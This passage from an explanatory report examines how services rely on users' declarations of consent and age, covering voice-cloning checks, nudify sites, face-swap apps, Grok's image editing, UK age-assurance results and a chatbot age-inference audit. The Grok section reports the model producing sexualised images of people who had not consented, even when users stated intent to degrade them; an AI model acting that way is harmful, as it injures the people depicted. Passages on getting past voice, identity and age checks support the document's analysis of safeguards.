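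Requiring a recording of a set statement is effective because a stranger whose voice someone wants to clone has almost certainly never said it on video. The service can transcribe the recording automatically and reject it if the words are wrong. But a transcript does not identify the speaker, so OpenAI and Microsoft also compare the voice in the recording with the voice to be cloned. The comparison will sometimes reject an honest speaker who has a cold or a bad microphone, though that person can usually try again.

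The Resemble AI test suggests that live recording alone is a weak check, because someone can play a recording into the microphone through a loudspeaker. Live recording is more useful when the speaker has to read a statement that changes every time, as in Hugging Face's design.

None of this stops someone who already has a good clone from another service. Software that detects synthetic speech could help, and Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs has partnered with Reality Defender, which makes such software. However, NBC reported that detectors often struggle to tell real speech from fake.

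Some companies also block the voices of well-known people by comparing each new sample with a list of voices they already hold, which requires no statement from anyone. Elections gave companies a reason to do so. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American non-profit, tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six tools and concluded that such tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). Veed told Proof News that it had begun to block famous politicians and celebrities automatically. ElevenLabs's list of "no-go voices" at the time covered only candidates in US presidential and UK general elections.

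A list of blocked voices might have stopped the Biden robocall. It can't protect private individuals, such as a grandchild whose voice is cloned, because no company has a list that covers everyone. It may also prevent a politician's own campaign from cloning the politician's voice unless the company makes exceptions.

Consumer Reports recommends that companies also collect credit card details, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer. Paying by card doesn't prove that the speaker consented, but unlike ticking a box, it raises the chance of being caught, though a criminal can use a stolen card. The price is a small deterrent. Speechify Studio's cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, and the complaint says the company charges for a full year at once, which comes to $228. A single successful call asking for $5,000 in bail would cover that more than 20 times over.

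Tracing works only if someone can link the audio to the service that produced it. When Proof News uploaded one of its clones to ElevenLabs' public detection tool, the tool gave a 98% probability that the audio came from ElevenLabs. None of the other publicly accessible services in the test offered such a tool, so a person who heard a fake recording of themselves often would not have known which company to contact.

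### The companies' replies and open-source tools

Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. ElevenLabs told Proof News that its professional version checks whether the voice belongs to the user, but the reporters had tested the $5 version, which does not. Claburn reports that several companies defended their practices when Consumer Reports questioned them in November 2024. According to the Speechify complaint, the company did not answer.

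Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, replied that having another tool read the script was "an unrealistic use case". He argued that anyone who could do that already had the clone they wanted and would gain nothing by making it again on a service that registers its users.

Keynejad's reply is partly right. Veed's check keeps out people who have only a clip, and those who get past it have usually found what they need elsewhere. But a second clone could be worth making if the first tool produced poor audio or restricted what the clone could say. Descript's free accounts, for example, limited cloned voices to a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Keynejad also concedes that each company's check depends on the others, and Proof News got past Veed's only because less careful services existed.

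Anyone with the necessary skill can download open-source voice-cloning software and run it on their own computer, with no account and no consent box. Even if every company adopted verified consent, a determined fraudster could still clone a voice. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source tools complicate matters but said it was still worth pressing American companies to protect consumers better.

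The effect of a company's check depends on how many people would switch to open-source tools. Brookman says that fraudsters mostly use commercial products, many of them free or very cheap, and the Biden robocall is a clear example. But he gives no figures on which tools are used in voice scams. The security firm NCC Group found in 2025 that people with limited technical skill and money could clone voices in real time, which suggests that organised fraudsters could switch fairly easily.

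Other users probably would not bother to get around a check for spoken consent. In 2024, police in Maryland accused a high school's former athletic director of using AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks, after the two had discussed the director's poor performance at work. Someone with a personal grudge may give up if the first few websites ask for the victim's spoken consent. Verified consent is therefore likely to do more against harassment and impulsive misuse than against organised fraud, though no study has measured either effect.

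### Senator Hassan's questions

In April 2026, US Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed about scams. She shared the letters first with Axios (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026), and the Joint Economic Committee (2026), on which she is the senior Democrat, published them. Her letter to ElevenLabs cites the Proof News and Consumer Reports tests and asks ten questions, most with several parts.

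Some of Hassan's questions concern the design of the consent check. She asks whether ElevenLabs requires users to record audio in real time or read a unique script, and if not, why not. The company does not require real-time recording for instant clones, since its instructions let users upload a file. Hassan also asks how ElevenLabs prevents people from cloning children's voices, which its rules forbid, and how it stops banned users from coming back, which a ban alone won't do if a new email address is enough to open another account.

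Hassan's most valuable questions are about figures that neither Consumer Reports nor Proof News could get from outside the company. She asks ElevenLabs how many attempts at cloning without consent it has detected, and how many of those it caught before the user had a working clone. She also asks what percentage of attempts to clone a "no-go" voice it stops in real time.

Such figures would still leave out every clone that nobody noticed, and a service that relies on a checkbox has few ways to detect them. If ElevenLabs had caught 90 attempts before the clone existed and 10 afterwards, it could report that it stopped 90%, however many others it had missed.

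## Undressing and face-swap tools that take the uploader's word

A voice-cloning company can ask to hear the speaker agree, but companies that alter photographs seldom ask anything of the person pictured. One image copied from social media is enough to make a fake nude of someone. If these companies mention consent at all, they usually take the uploader's word for it.

The uploader is in a poor position to attest that the person pictured consents. Unlike a child who lies to get past an age gate, the uploader is not the person the rule protects. That person usually does not know about the upload and so cannot contradict the uploader, and may find out only after other people have seen the image. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites a count of publicly reported incidents by the news outlets Wired and Indicator, which covers 90 schools and more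 than 600 students since 2023.

### Websites that sell undressing

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 websites that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. They took their list from non-profit organisations and from "top apps" articles that anyone could find through Google. In July 2024 they went through each site as a new customer would, from the landing page to account deletion, and noted every question and condition. They considered it unethical to upload photographs, so the study covers the sites' requirements and advertising but not the images they produced.

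Ten of the 20 sites required the consent of the person in the picture in their terms of service, usually in a single sentence. Seven of those also mentioned it where users would see it, during the age confirmation or just before they made an image. The other ten had no such requirement, and none of the 20 checked whether the person had consented.

Fourteen of the sites asked users to confirm that they were adults, although five of these showed nude or partly blurred images first. Only seven required the person in the picture to be an adult, and all seven stated that rule only in their terms of service.

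Offlimits' *10 Nudify websites examined* describes upload tests that the Dutch foundation, which campaigns against online sexual abuse, ran in November 2025. The testers used pictures generated by ChatGPT that appeared to show women of about 30 and 20 and children of about 14 and 6. Some sites displayed a pop-up saying that users were responsible for their photographs and must not use pictures of people who had not consented. But none of the ten asked at upload whether the user was the person in the picture or had that person's permission.

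Most of the sites accepted the pictures of children and produced fake nudes from them. A few refused, with a message that the service was not suitable for photographs of minors. Those few checked the picture instead of relying on the user's word, which suggests the others could have too.

Lai's *A year on* (2025) reports similar results from the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, which visited 21 sites in the same month after finding them through ordinary search engines. Some sites mentioned consent in their FAQs, but none enforced it at upload, which Lai calls an "illusion of consent". The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counts 181 websites that offer such tools, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Of the 163 that people in the UK could open in April 2026, two verified that users were adults, 61 asked them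 to click "yes" and 100 did neither.

None of these studies measured how often users' declarations were false. That would mean finding the people in the pictures and asking them.

### What the declaration does for the operator

Undressing sites mainly sell the non-consensual images that their consent rules forbid. Nineteen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied specialised in women, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found promotional language about undressing "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends". Consensual demand is probably small, because a user whose partner is willing can take a photograph, though some people have legitimate uses, such as adult performers who want pictures of themselves.

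This changes who a check turns away. In the invented voice-cloning example, most of the people turned away were honest. Suppose instead that 900 of an undressing site's 1,000 users lack consent. The same check, which stops 90% of harmful users and 5% of honest ones, would turn away 810 users who lack consent and 5 who have it. Inconvenience to honest users would hardly be a concern, but the operator would lose more than four-fifths of its customers. The operator would also struggle to afford staff to review each picture, since Gibson and colleagues found that the sites' cheapest paid plans charge an average of about 31 cents an image.

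The operator loses hardly any customers by requiring a declaration, and can then blame the user when somebody complains. The declaration may also reassure companies that the site depends on, which probably find it easier to tolerate a site that officially serves consenting adults. Of Gibson's 20 sites, twelve let users sign in with a Google account and eight offered payment through PayPal. This explanation is an inference from the operators' incentives, since the operators were not asked in the study why they had written their terms.

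Consent wording may also reassure users. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes articles that recommend tools for undressing women, then add that ethical use requires permission or the user's own pictures. Readers can still use the recommended tools without meeting that condition.

*New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025) summarises research by Kaylee Williams of Columbia Journalism School that found the same contradiction. To reduce ethical and legal risks, Williams excluded apps that did not require users or subjects to be adults, so her sample cannot show how common such rules are. The 29 apps she kept openly promoted the user's control and the subject's lack of consent. Yet almost half had a procedure for removing images, and some of these procedures explicitly covered images made without consent. Operators who set up a procedure for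 removing non-consensual images presumably expect customers to make them.

To request a takedown, the affected person must first discover that the image exists and then work out which site made it. Deleting the image from the site's servers does not remove copies that the user has already saved or sent to others.

### Face-swap apps whose terms forbid what they allow

Face-swap apps put one person's face on another person's body. Developers advertise them for jokes, film scenes and pictures with friends, but the same software can put a classmate's face on a nude body. To find out whether ordinary apps prevented this, Daffalla and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They excluded 265, mostly because they had no face-swap feature, accepted only the developer's own background pictures or no longer worked.

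The researchers tested the remaining 155 apps by hand. In each one, they tried to place the face from a clothed portrait on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images of a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin. All four swaps worked in 109 apps, or 70%. Another 16 apps blocked some of the swaps, and 30 blocked all of them.

No app described itself in the store as an undressing tool, and many had terms that forbade what the researchers had just done. The table compares apps that had two relevant rules with apps that did not, including 49 for which the researchers found no terms of service. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

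| Rule in the app's terms | Apps with the rule that allowed all four nude swaps | Apps without the rule that allowed all four nude swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Users need the consent of the person depicted | 27 of 38 (71%) | 82 of 117 (70%) |
| No sexually explicit content | 36 of 52 (69%) | 73 of 103 (71%) |

The researchers therefore couldn't infer from a developer's consent requirement whether the app had a working filter. This is probably because developers copy standard terms without thinking about what their software can do. Only 17 of the 155 apps had terms that specifically addressed misuse of the AI features. Some apps also warned users against explicit material, but every one of them still performed the swap.

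The study probably undercounts unsafe apps because it left out those that only swap faces in videos. It also used a single search term, so the 70% figure applies to apps found by searching for "face swap", not to image editors in general.

*Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, a 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, describes an image editor that warned the tester its "security check" was off and asked for confirmation that the tester was over 18, which did nothing to protect the woman in the photograph. The app then produced a nude image of her, although she had been fully dressed in the original. Another app's terms banned pornographic content, but it still put a clothed woman's face into a topless video. A companion chatbot refused to show a woman topless but put her in a bikini. Its maker said that users "bear sole responsibility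 for the content they seek to generate".

Two other developers said they had changed their software. One had built its app on Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It said it had not known Grok could produce such images, and told the Tech Transparency Project that it had tightened the moderation settings. The other said it had added safeguards. If these accounts are accurate, the developers could have prevented the images all along, and doing so cost them little because they had other features to sell.

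### What Grok asked its users

General image services can also stop offering undressing without losing most of their customers, but xAI was slow to do so with Grok, which is built into the social network X. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) describes what happened. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the next 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate does not cover how many images were nude or made without consent.

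xAI restricted image generation to paying users around 9 January. On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing.

Grok's users appear to have made no declaration about consent beyond accepting the general terms. In court, xAI and X cited terms of service that prohibited such images, but the judgment mentions no consent box or question. According to the judgment, Offlimits used Grok on 9 March to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man, and Grok did not check whether he agreed, which nobody disputed.

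In a January test by Reuters, published in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented scenarios in which the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January, including 17 in which the reporters had said they would use the images to degrade the person, and in 29 of 43 attempts near the end of the month. A consent checkbox would have added little, because Grok often produced the images even after users said the subject had not consented.

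ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests. But the reporters had told those chatbots, too, that the subjects did not consent, so the test does not show whether they would have refused a user who falsely claimed permission, which is the situation a consent declaration is supposed to deal with.

xAI later strengthened its controls. The Tech Transparency Project found that Grok's own phone apps blocked attempts to undress women, although the independent app built on Grok had not. Users kept trying. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 15,000 posts in March 2026 asking Grok to change a woman's appearance, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped producing the images.

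Offlimits sued xAI and X in February 2026, and the Amsterdam court ruled in its favour on 26 March. The companies argued that the user creates the image and merely "uses Grok as a tool". The judge held that the court could issue an injunction whoever was liable for the images, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is the appropriate party to prevent unlawful ones. The interim order forbids xAI from generating sexual images showing people living in the Netherlands undressed without their express consent. Violations carry a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

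The order depends on whether the person in the picture agreed, so a user's false assurance would not help xAI comply. Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, interprets the ruling as a worldwide ban in practice because Grok does not verify where the people in photographs live. The same reasoning applies to consent, since a service that cannot tell who has agreed can be sure of complying only if it refuses everyone.

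### Refusing the image whatever the user declares

A provider that takes this approach can screen the written request, the uploaded picture or the finished image. It does not need to know who is in the picture or what they agreed to, and a user gains nothing by lying about consent. The 30 face-swap apps that blocked every nude swap worked this way.

The filters still make mistakes. Of the 16 apps in Daffalla's study that blocked some swaps, eight failed only on a picture of a dark-skinned person and three only on a picture of a light-skinned person. The most popular app in the study, with more than 100 million Android installs, let through only the picture of the dark-skinned man. The numbers are small, but they suggest that filters may protect some groups less well than others. xAI's lawyers told the Amsterdam court that nobody could guarantee complete success.

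Providers also have to decide what to refuse. The Tech Transparency Project retested two apps that had produced nudes in earlier tests and found that they now produced images of people in bikinis but not nudes. A picture of a colleague in a bikini can still humiliate them, as the Reuters scenarios were designed to show, but a filter that blocked all swimwear would hinder clothing shops that use AI to display their products.

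Adults who do consent bear the larger burden. A performer who wants an explicit image of herself gets the same refusal as someone targeting a former girlfriend. The loss is modest for a general image service, because most of its customers want something else.

Google's app store similarly bans developers from offering apps that claim to undress people. The wording the Tech Transparency Project quotes has no exception for consent. Apple removed 15 of the apps in the investigation, and Google removed seven.

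Legislators have less freedom to ignore consent. Daffalla and colleagues point out that explicit images made with the subject's agreement are generally legal in the United States, so a law banning the software or requiring filters could face a First Amendment challenge. They expect the first state ban on undressing apps, which Minnesota passed in April 2026, to be a test case.

The European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a ban on AI services that undress people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). Daffalla and colleagues write that the provisional EU rules cover general-purpose apps that lack safeguards as well as dedicated undressing tools. Under such a rule, a face-swap developer could not rely on a consent clause in its terms of service.

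### Consent from the person in the picture

A service that wants to allow consensual images has to get consent directly from the person depicted. Gibson and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from the pornography industry. American producers keep records, known as 2257 forms, of identity documents showing that performers are adults. Pornhub's staff review every upload, and OnlyFans repeatedly compares the faces in its creators' content with their verified identities. An undressing tool could similarly require an identity document and a live picture of the face from the person in the photograph, and run only if both matched the upload.

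A matching face would show that the right person had taken part, but the service would still have to ask them what they were agreeing to. A partner could also pressure them into agreeing. The company would hold identity documents alongside sexual images, which would be very useful to a blackmailer. Gibson and colleagues say researchers still need to establish whether anyone can verify consent reliably while protecting privacy.

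OpenAI tried getting consent from the person depicted in ordinary videos through "cameo", a likeness feature in Sora, an app it launched in September 2025. That person first recorded themselves in the app, speaking and moving their head, so that OpenAI could check that they were present and capture their face and voice. They then chose who could put them in videos: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see any video that used their likeness, delete it or withdraw permission.

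The feature gave people far more control than an uploader's declaration, but it had gaps. Soon after the launch, the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender said it had got past the identity check by impersonating well-known people. Users who opened their likeness to everyone had agreed to appear in videos without knowing what they would show, and OpenAI soon let them add restrictions, such as no political content. The feature could not protect dead people, because they could not record themselves, and OpenAI let users depict historical figures without permission. After users made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI blocked his likeness in October 2025 at his estate's request. In March 2026, about six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was shutting Sora down.

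## Self-declared ages online and their replacement in the United Kingdom

Although age is easier to check than consent, social networks relied for years on the birth date a new user typed, as chatbot companies have. In July 2025, British law began requiring many services to verify users' ages. Ofcom, which enforces that law, has surveyed children about the false ages they gave and the checks that followed, making this the best-measured case of a check replacing a declaration.

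### Children with adult accounts

Ofcom's surveys estimated children's "user ages", meaning their current ages according to their social media accounts. Researchers calculated these from the birth date children said they had entered and how long they said they had had the account.

The polling firm Yonder ran the first survey in July 2022, with 1,039 social media users aged 8 to 17. According to Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022), 32% of those with their own profile were registered as 18 or older. Among 8 to 12-year-olds, who were too young to have an account on most of the platforms, the figure was 23%. A parent or guardian helped up to two-thirds of these younger children set up a profile, so parents may have approved many of the false ages.

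Another polling firm, YouGov, ran the later surveys. The results up to 2024 come from Ofcom's *Children’s User Age Wave 3*.

| Fieldwork | Children aged 8 to 17 with a profile whose user age was 18 or over |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | 32% |
| August 2023 | 22% |
| January 2024 | 21% |
| August 2024 | 22% |

The drop after 2022 may reflect changes to the survey rather than greater honesty among children. From 2023 the survey also asked whether they had changed their birth date since opening the account, and about a quarter said they had. Ofcom warns that ignoring such changes may exaggerate the number of false ages, and that the 2022 result is not directly comparable with the others. The survey also grew from six platforms to ten. The three later results are comparable with each other and differ only slightly.

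Even the later figures are rough. In August 2024 a fifth of the children could not remember what age they had given, so the researchers assumed that any of them who had joined before 13 had claimed to be 13. Some children probably would not admit to giving a false age, and Ofcom treats its estimates as minimums.

Ofcom ran a fourth wave in early 2025 but cancelled the fifth. Its notice, *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, explains that the method was "no longer feasible" because of the changing online landscape and Ofcom's new child protection codes. One likely difficulty is that the birth date a user types no longer determines an account's age once platforms start correcting it. The series therefore cannot show whether fewer children had adult accounts after the law changed.

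### How a false age carries forward

An account gets older along with the child, so a false age given at sign-up stays wrong by the same number of years:

account age = real age + (age claimed at sign-up − real age at sign-up).

A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 gets an account with a young teenager's settings. When the child is 14, the account lists their age as 17, which is old enough for features that some platforms open at 16, such as direct messaging. If the child had claimed to be 14 instead, they would have an adult account at 14.

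| Real age when claiming to be 13 | Real age when the account reaches 16 | Real age when the account reaches 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 13 |
| 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 12 | 15 | 17 |

Children who lie about their age earliest therefore get adult accounts at the youngest ages. They only wanted to join a site their friends used, and may never have claimed to be adults or wanted to see adult material. They may also have forgotten the date of birth they typed. The August 2024 survey fits this pattern, with 17% of 8 to 12-year-olds with a profile having an adult user age, compared with 26% of 13 to 15-year-olds.

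### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Online Safety Act 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. Since January 2025 it has required sites that publish their own pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance. On 25 July 2025 a similar duty took effect for services that let users share content and that children are likely to use. These services must use highly effective checks to keep children from seeing pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, unless they ban all such content.

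A pornography site has to check visitors' ages before showing them any pornography. A social network can let people join without an age check and require one only when they try to open adult material. The Act does not require companies to set a minimum age or to use highly effective checks to enforce one, so a 10-year-old may still be able to join a social network by claiming to be 13.

Ofcom judges an age check by four criteria. The right-hand column of this table applies them to a typed birth date.

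| Criterion | Meaning | A typed birth date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | Determines age correctly in laboratory tests | Fails, because the result is whatever the user types |
| Robustness | Determines age correctly in real use | Fails, because a child can simply enter another year |
| Reliability | Gives reproducible results based on trustworthy evidence | Fails, because the only evidence is the user's word |
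| Fairness | Avoids or minimises bias | No obvious problem, since it requires no documents and treats everyone alike |

Ofcom's *Children's access assessment tool* rules out self-declaration and lists seven methods that can be highly effective: matching a face to photo identification, estimating age from a face, and checking age through a bank, credit card, mobile network, email address or digital identity service. Ofcom's *Age assurance and children's access* also rules out, as age checks, online payments that a person under 18 could make.

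A method on the approved list can still fail if a company sets it up badly. Software that estimates age from a face can be wrong by a few years, so Ofcom recommends a "challenge age" above 18. A service might set it at 21 and ask anyone who appears younger for a second form of proof. Ofcom also expects a liveness check, so that a child can't pass by holding up a photograph of an adult.

### The first six months of checks

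Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), published in July, examines 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. These 32 services carried out more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. The total counts some people several times and is a poor measure of how many children the checks stopped. On average, 57.8% of the users who completed a check passed, but the rest included adults who looked younger than the challenge age.

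Ofcom also surveyed about 1,000 children with social media profiles every two months. Among those who said a service had asked them to prove their age, the share who had faced a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025, just before the duties began, to 43% in January 2026. These percentages exclude children whom no service had asked, so they don't show what share of all British children had faced such a check. They are good evidence that stronger checks became more common, but they don't measure whether those checks worked.

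Among the companies that gave Ofcom enough information, the median cost was about 6p per age check, and none paid an average of more than 30p. Smaller companies told Ofcom that the costs were a greater burden for them.

Four of the nine social media services still began by asking users their age, then used software to infer from each user's behaviour whether the answer was true. Ofcom compared the number of users whom these services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that they had missed many children. Part of the gap may exist because Ofcom's estimates included people who browsed without logging in, while the services mostly counted accounts.

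Inference also takes time, because the software needs a record of behaviour to analyse. If a service trusts the declared age in the meantime, it is relying on attestation. Ofcom therefore expects services to apply their child protections to everyone they have not yet found to be an adult, whatever their declared age. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026), a press release issued with the report, announced an investigation into whether TikTok was meeting its duties to protect children.

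The dating services used approved methods but left out important safeguards. Two of the four had no liveness check, and several used face estimation without a challenge age. In December 2025, 12% of 15 to 17-year-olds who used the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May. The samples contained only 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December, so a fall of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Still, teenage visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app in December, depending on the app, which suggests that some had got past the checks. The dating services have since begun to add the missing safeguards.

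### What children saw before and after

The checks are meant to reduce the harmful material that children see. In March and April 2025, 70% of 11 to 17-year-olds told Ofcom they had seen at least one kind of harmful content in the previous four weeks. In November and December, after the duties began, 73% did. About 1,400 children answered the first survey and 1,600 the second. If both were random samples, the true change would probably be between zero and a rise of about six percentage points, making a large fall unlikely.

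That result is disappointing, but it is not strong evidence that age checks do nothing. The survey counts a child who saw one harmful video the same as a child who saw 50, so it could miss a large drop in how much children saw. Its definition of harmful content also includes bullying, hatred and violence, for which the Act doesn't require age checks. On a different question, the share of children who had come across something inappropriate that upset or scared them fell from 29% to 24%.

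Ofcom also could not have attributed any improvement to age checks alone, because the duties that began in July 2025 also covered how services moderate and recommend content, and the survey had no comparison group of similar children unaffected by the law. Ofcom acknowledges that its research cannot establish cause and effect.

The evidence on pornography is better because it doesn't depend on children's memories. Ofcom monitored the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14, each for 28 days, between October 2025 and March 2026. About 8% visited a pornography site, but that includes children who saw only a request to prove their age. Half of these children, or 4% of the whole group, visited only sites with age checks, while the rest reached at least one site that showed pornography without a check. Of all the visits, 65% lasted less than 10 seconds and 87% less than 30.

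Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier phase, before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to eight. Five children are too few for a general estimate, but a drop that large is hard to explain without the age check.

### Evasion and migration

Some children got around the checks by going to other sites. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the first phase of the study and 25 different pornography sites in the second. Ofcom also describes a boy of the same age who tried 15 sites in a single session, switching between them and Google for 25 minutes. Almost half of the pornography sites that children in the study visited had no age check.

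Search engines made it easy to find sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. When Ofcom searched for general pornographic terms, 33% of the results on Google's first page and 54% on Bing's led to such sites.

Adults also moved to sites without age checks. Ofcom compared traffic to 58 pornography sites and found that visitor numbers fell sharply at those that introduced checks. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. A company that complies can therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, which gives smaller sites a reason to wait until Ofcom forces them to act.

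Migration to other sites explains only part of the decline. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, but would have stayed about the same if everyone had switched sites. Some people stopped visiting or visited less, and others disappeared from the figures by using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a British user appear to be in another country.

Ofcom's latest analysis puts the number of people in the UK using VPN apps each day at 2.2 million, up from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025. An earlier analysis, based on another company's data, showed the number falling back after an initial jump. Neither analysis shows how many users were children. In a March 2026 survey of 11 to 17-year-olds, a quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people.

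VPNs may not be the main way children get around the checks. Ofcom cites a May 2026 report by Internet Matters, the online safety organisation, in which only 7% of the children who said they had bypassed age checks had used a VPN. Children can also use an adult's account or ask a parent or older sibling to complete the check, and a document check can't do much when a parent is willing to provide their own documents. Internet Matters told Ofcom that some parents also help their children use VPNs to get around the checks, just as many parents had helped set up underage accounts.

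Other people have tried to fool the checks with fake driving licences and characters from computer games. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell the checks, told Ofcom that such tricks usually work only where a service has weakened or switched off its safeguards. Its members stand to benefit from that explanation, but the missing liveness checks on dating apps show that some services do leave out safeguards.

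In another Ofcom survey, 5% of children said they had got around a highly effective check in the past year. That is a share of all the children surveyed, including those who never met a check or never tried to get past one, so comparing it with the 22% who had adult user ages in 2024 does not show that checks are several times better than declarations. To calculate a miss rate, Ofcom would need to know how many children attempted a check and how many of them passed. Children may also be reluctant to admit evasion to a researcher.

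### The leak of identity documents

A stolen passport photograph reveals more than a typed birth date and can help a criminal impersonate its owner. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a security breach involving 5CA, an outside company that handled customer service. According to Ofcom, the breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, which 5CA used to review appeals about age.

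Some of those users were presumably adults whom a first check had wrongly judged too young. If so, that mistake led to both their loss of access and the exposure of their documents. A service needs an appeals process to correct such mistakes, but appeals can leave it holding users' documents even if the original check stored nothing.

People who have never had their data leaked also fear leaks. One participant in an Ofcom study said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". Ofcom also surveyed people who had stopped using online pornography over concerns about proving their age, and 94% gave at least one reason to do with personal data. Such worries may push some adults towards sites that don't ask for proof of age, including sites that ignore the law in other ways.

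### Ofcom's replies and the ban for under-16s

Ofcom accepts that people can get around every method. Its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) argues for several layers of protection, involving app stores, operating systems and devices as well as websites. A phone with a record that its owner was a child could block sites that have no age check of their own, though the child could get around this too by borrowing a phone.

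Ofcom has responded with enforcement to users moving to sites without age checks. By July 2026 it had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had either introduced age checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers, one of them £1.35 million. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom to make unprotected sites harder to find. Of the 100 most popular pornography services in the UK, 64 had age checks in June 2026, up from 41 the previous August, and another ten blocked British visitors. The other 26 did neither, and thousands of smaller sites fall outside the top 100.

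Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, say companies must obey both online safety and data protection rules and may not trade one off against the other. Of the 32 services, 21 told Ofcom they kept no personal data from their checks or limited how long they kept it. Two social media services analysed faces on the user's device, so the image never reached a server. These measures reduce the privacy risk, but most of the evidence for them comes from the companies. The Discord breach also involved a contractor handling appeals, which a company's promise about its main age check might not cover.

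The law firm RPC's *Online Safety* points out that Ofcom's July report did not consider minimum-age gates, and argues from Ofcom's findings that the current measures will not greatly reduce harm to children. Ofcom left out those gates because the Act does not require them, but it agrees that social media companies have failed to enforce their age limits properly.

The government plans to close that gap by banning social media for under-16s. The ban is due to start in March 2027 and to cover ten of the biggest platforms. To prepare, Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) in October. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom backed four methods: photo identification, bank records, digital identity services and face estimation, preferably with a second method as backup. Ofcom rejected self-declaration, contract terms and parental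 consent. It also removed credit card, mobile network and email checks from the list because they can only show that someone is 18.

Checking that a user is at least 16 is harder than checking that they are at least 18 because teenagers have fewer records. Ofcom estimates that 94% of 16 and 17-year-olds have photo identification and about 90% have a bank account, so some who are old enough will struggle to prove it. Platforms may be able to infer some adults' ages from their past activity, but Ofcom expects many adults will have to complete a check too.

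## Age limits on AI chatbots

Chatbot companies have mostly enforced age limits the way social networks used to. They set a minimum age in their terms, often 13 with a parent's permission needed until 18, and ask new users for a date of birth. Several also let people chat without an account, which skips the birth-date question at sign-up.

Many younger children use chatbots anyway. In June 2026 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17, and 1,138 parents, for the think tank interface. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 40% of the 11 and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. It also reports that 16% regularly used AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, though the two groups may overlap. Of the 11 and 12-year-olds who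 used generative AI, 14% confided in it. These figures do not measure how many children typed a false birth date, and some had no need to. Google, for example, admits children to its Gemini chatbot through parent-supervised accounts.

### The chatbot audit

Figueira and colleagues tested whether chatbots can infer from a conversation that the user is a child, and whether they act on it. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 scripted chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. The privacy policies of all five exclude children under 13, though Google makes an exception for supervised accounts.

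The researchers wrote the scripts themselves because they knew of no collection of real chats between children and chatbots. They posed as children of 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and as teenagers and adults for comparison. Some of the child scripts stated an age, a birthday or a school year ("i am in kindrgartin"). Others hinted at the child's age by asking a second-grade maths question or mentioning a television show for that age group. After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. They ended every chat by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot would still respond.

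Most chats contained a single clue. In the longer ones, the child characters gave six hints and then stated their age in five different ways. A guess counted as correct if it was under 13, even if it was wrong by several years.

| Age of the character | Correct after one explicit statement | Correct after one hint | Correct after six hints |
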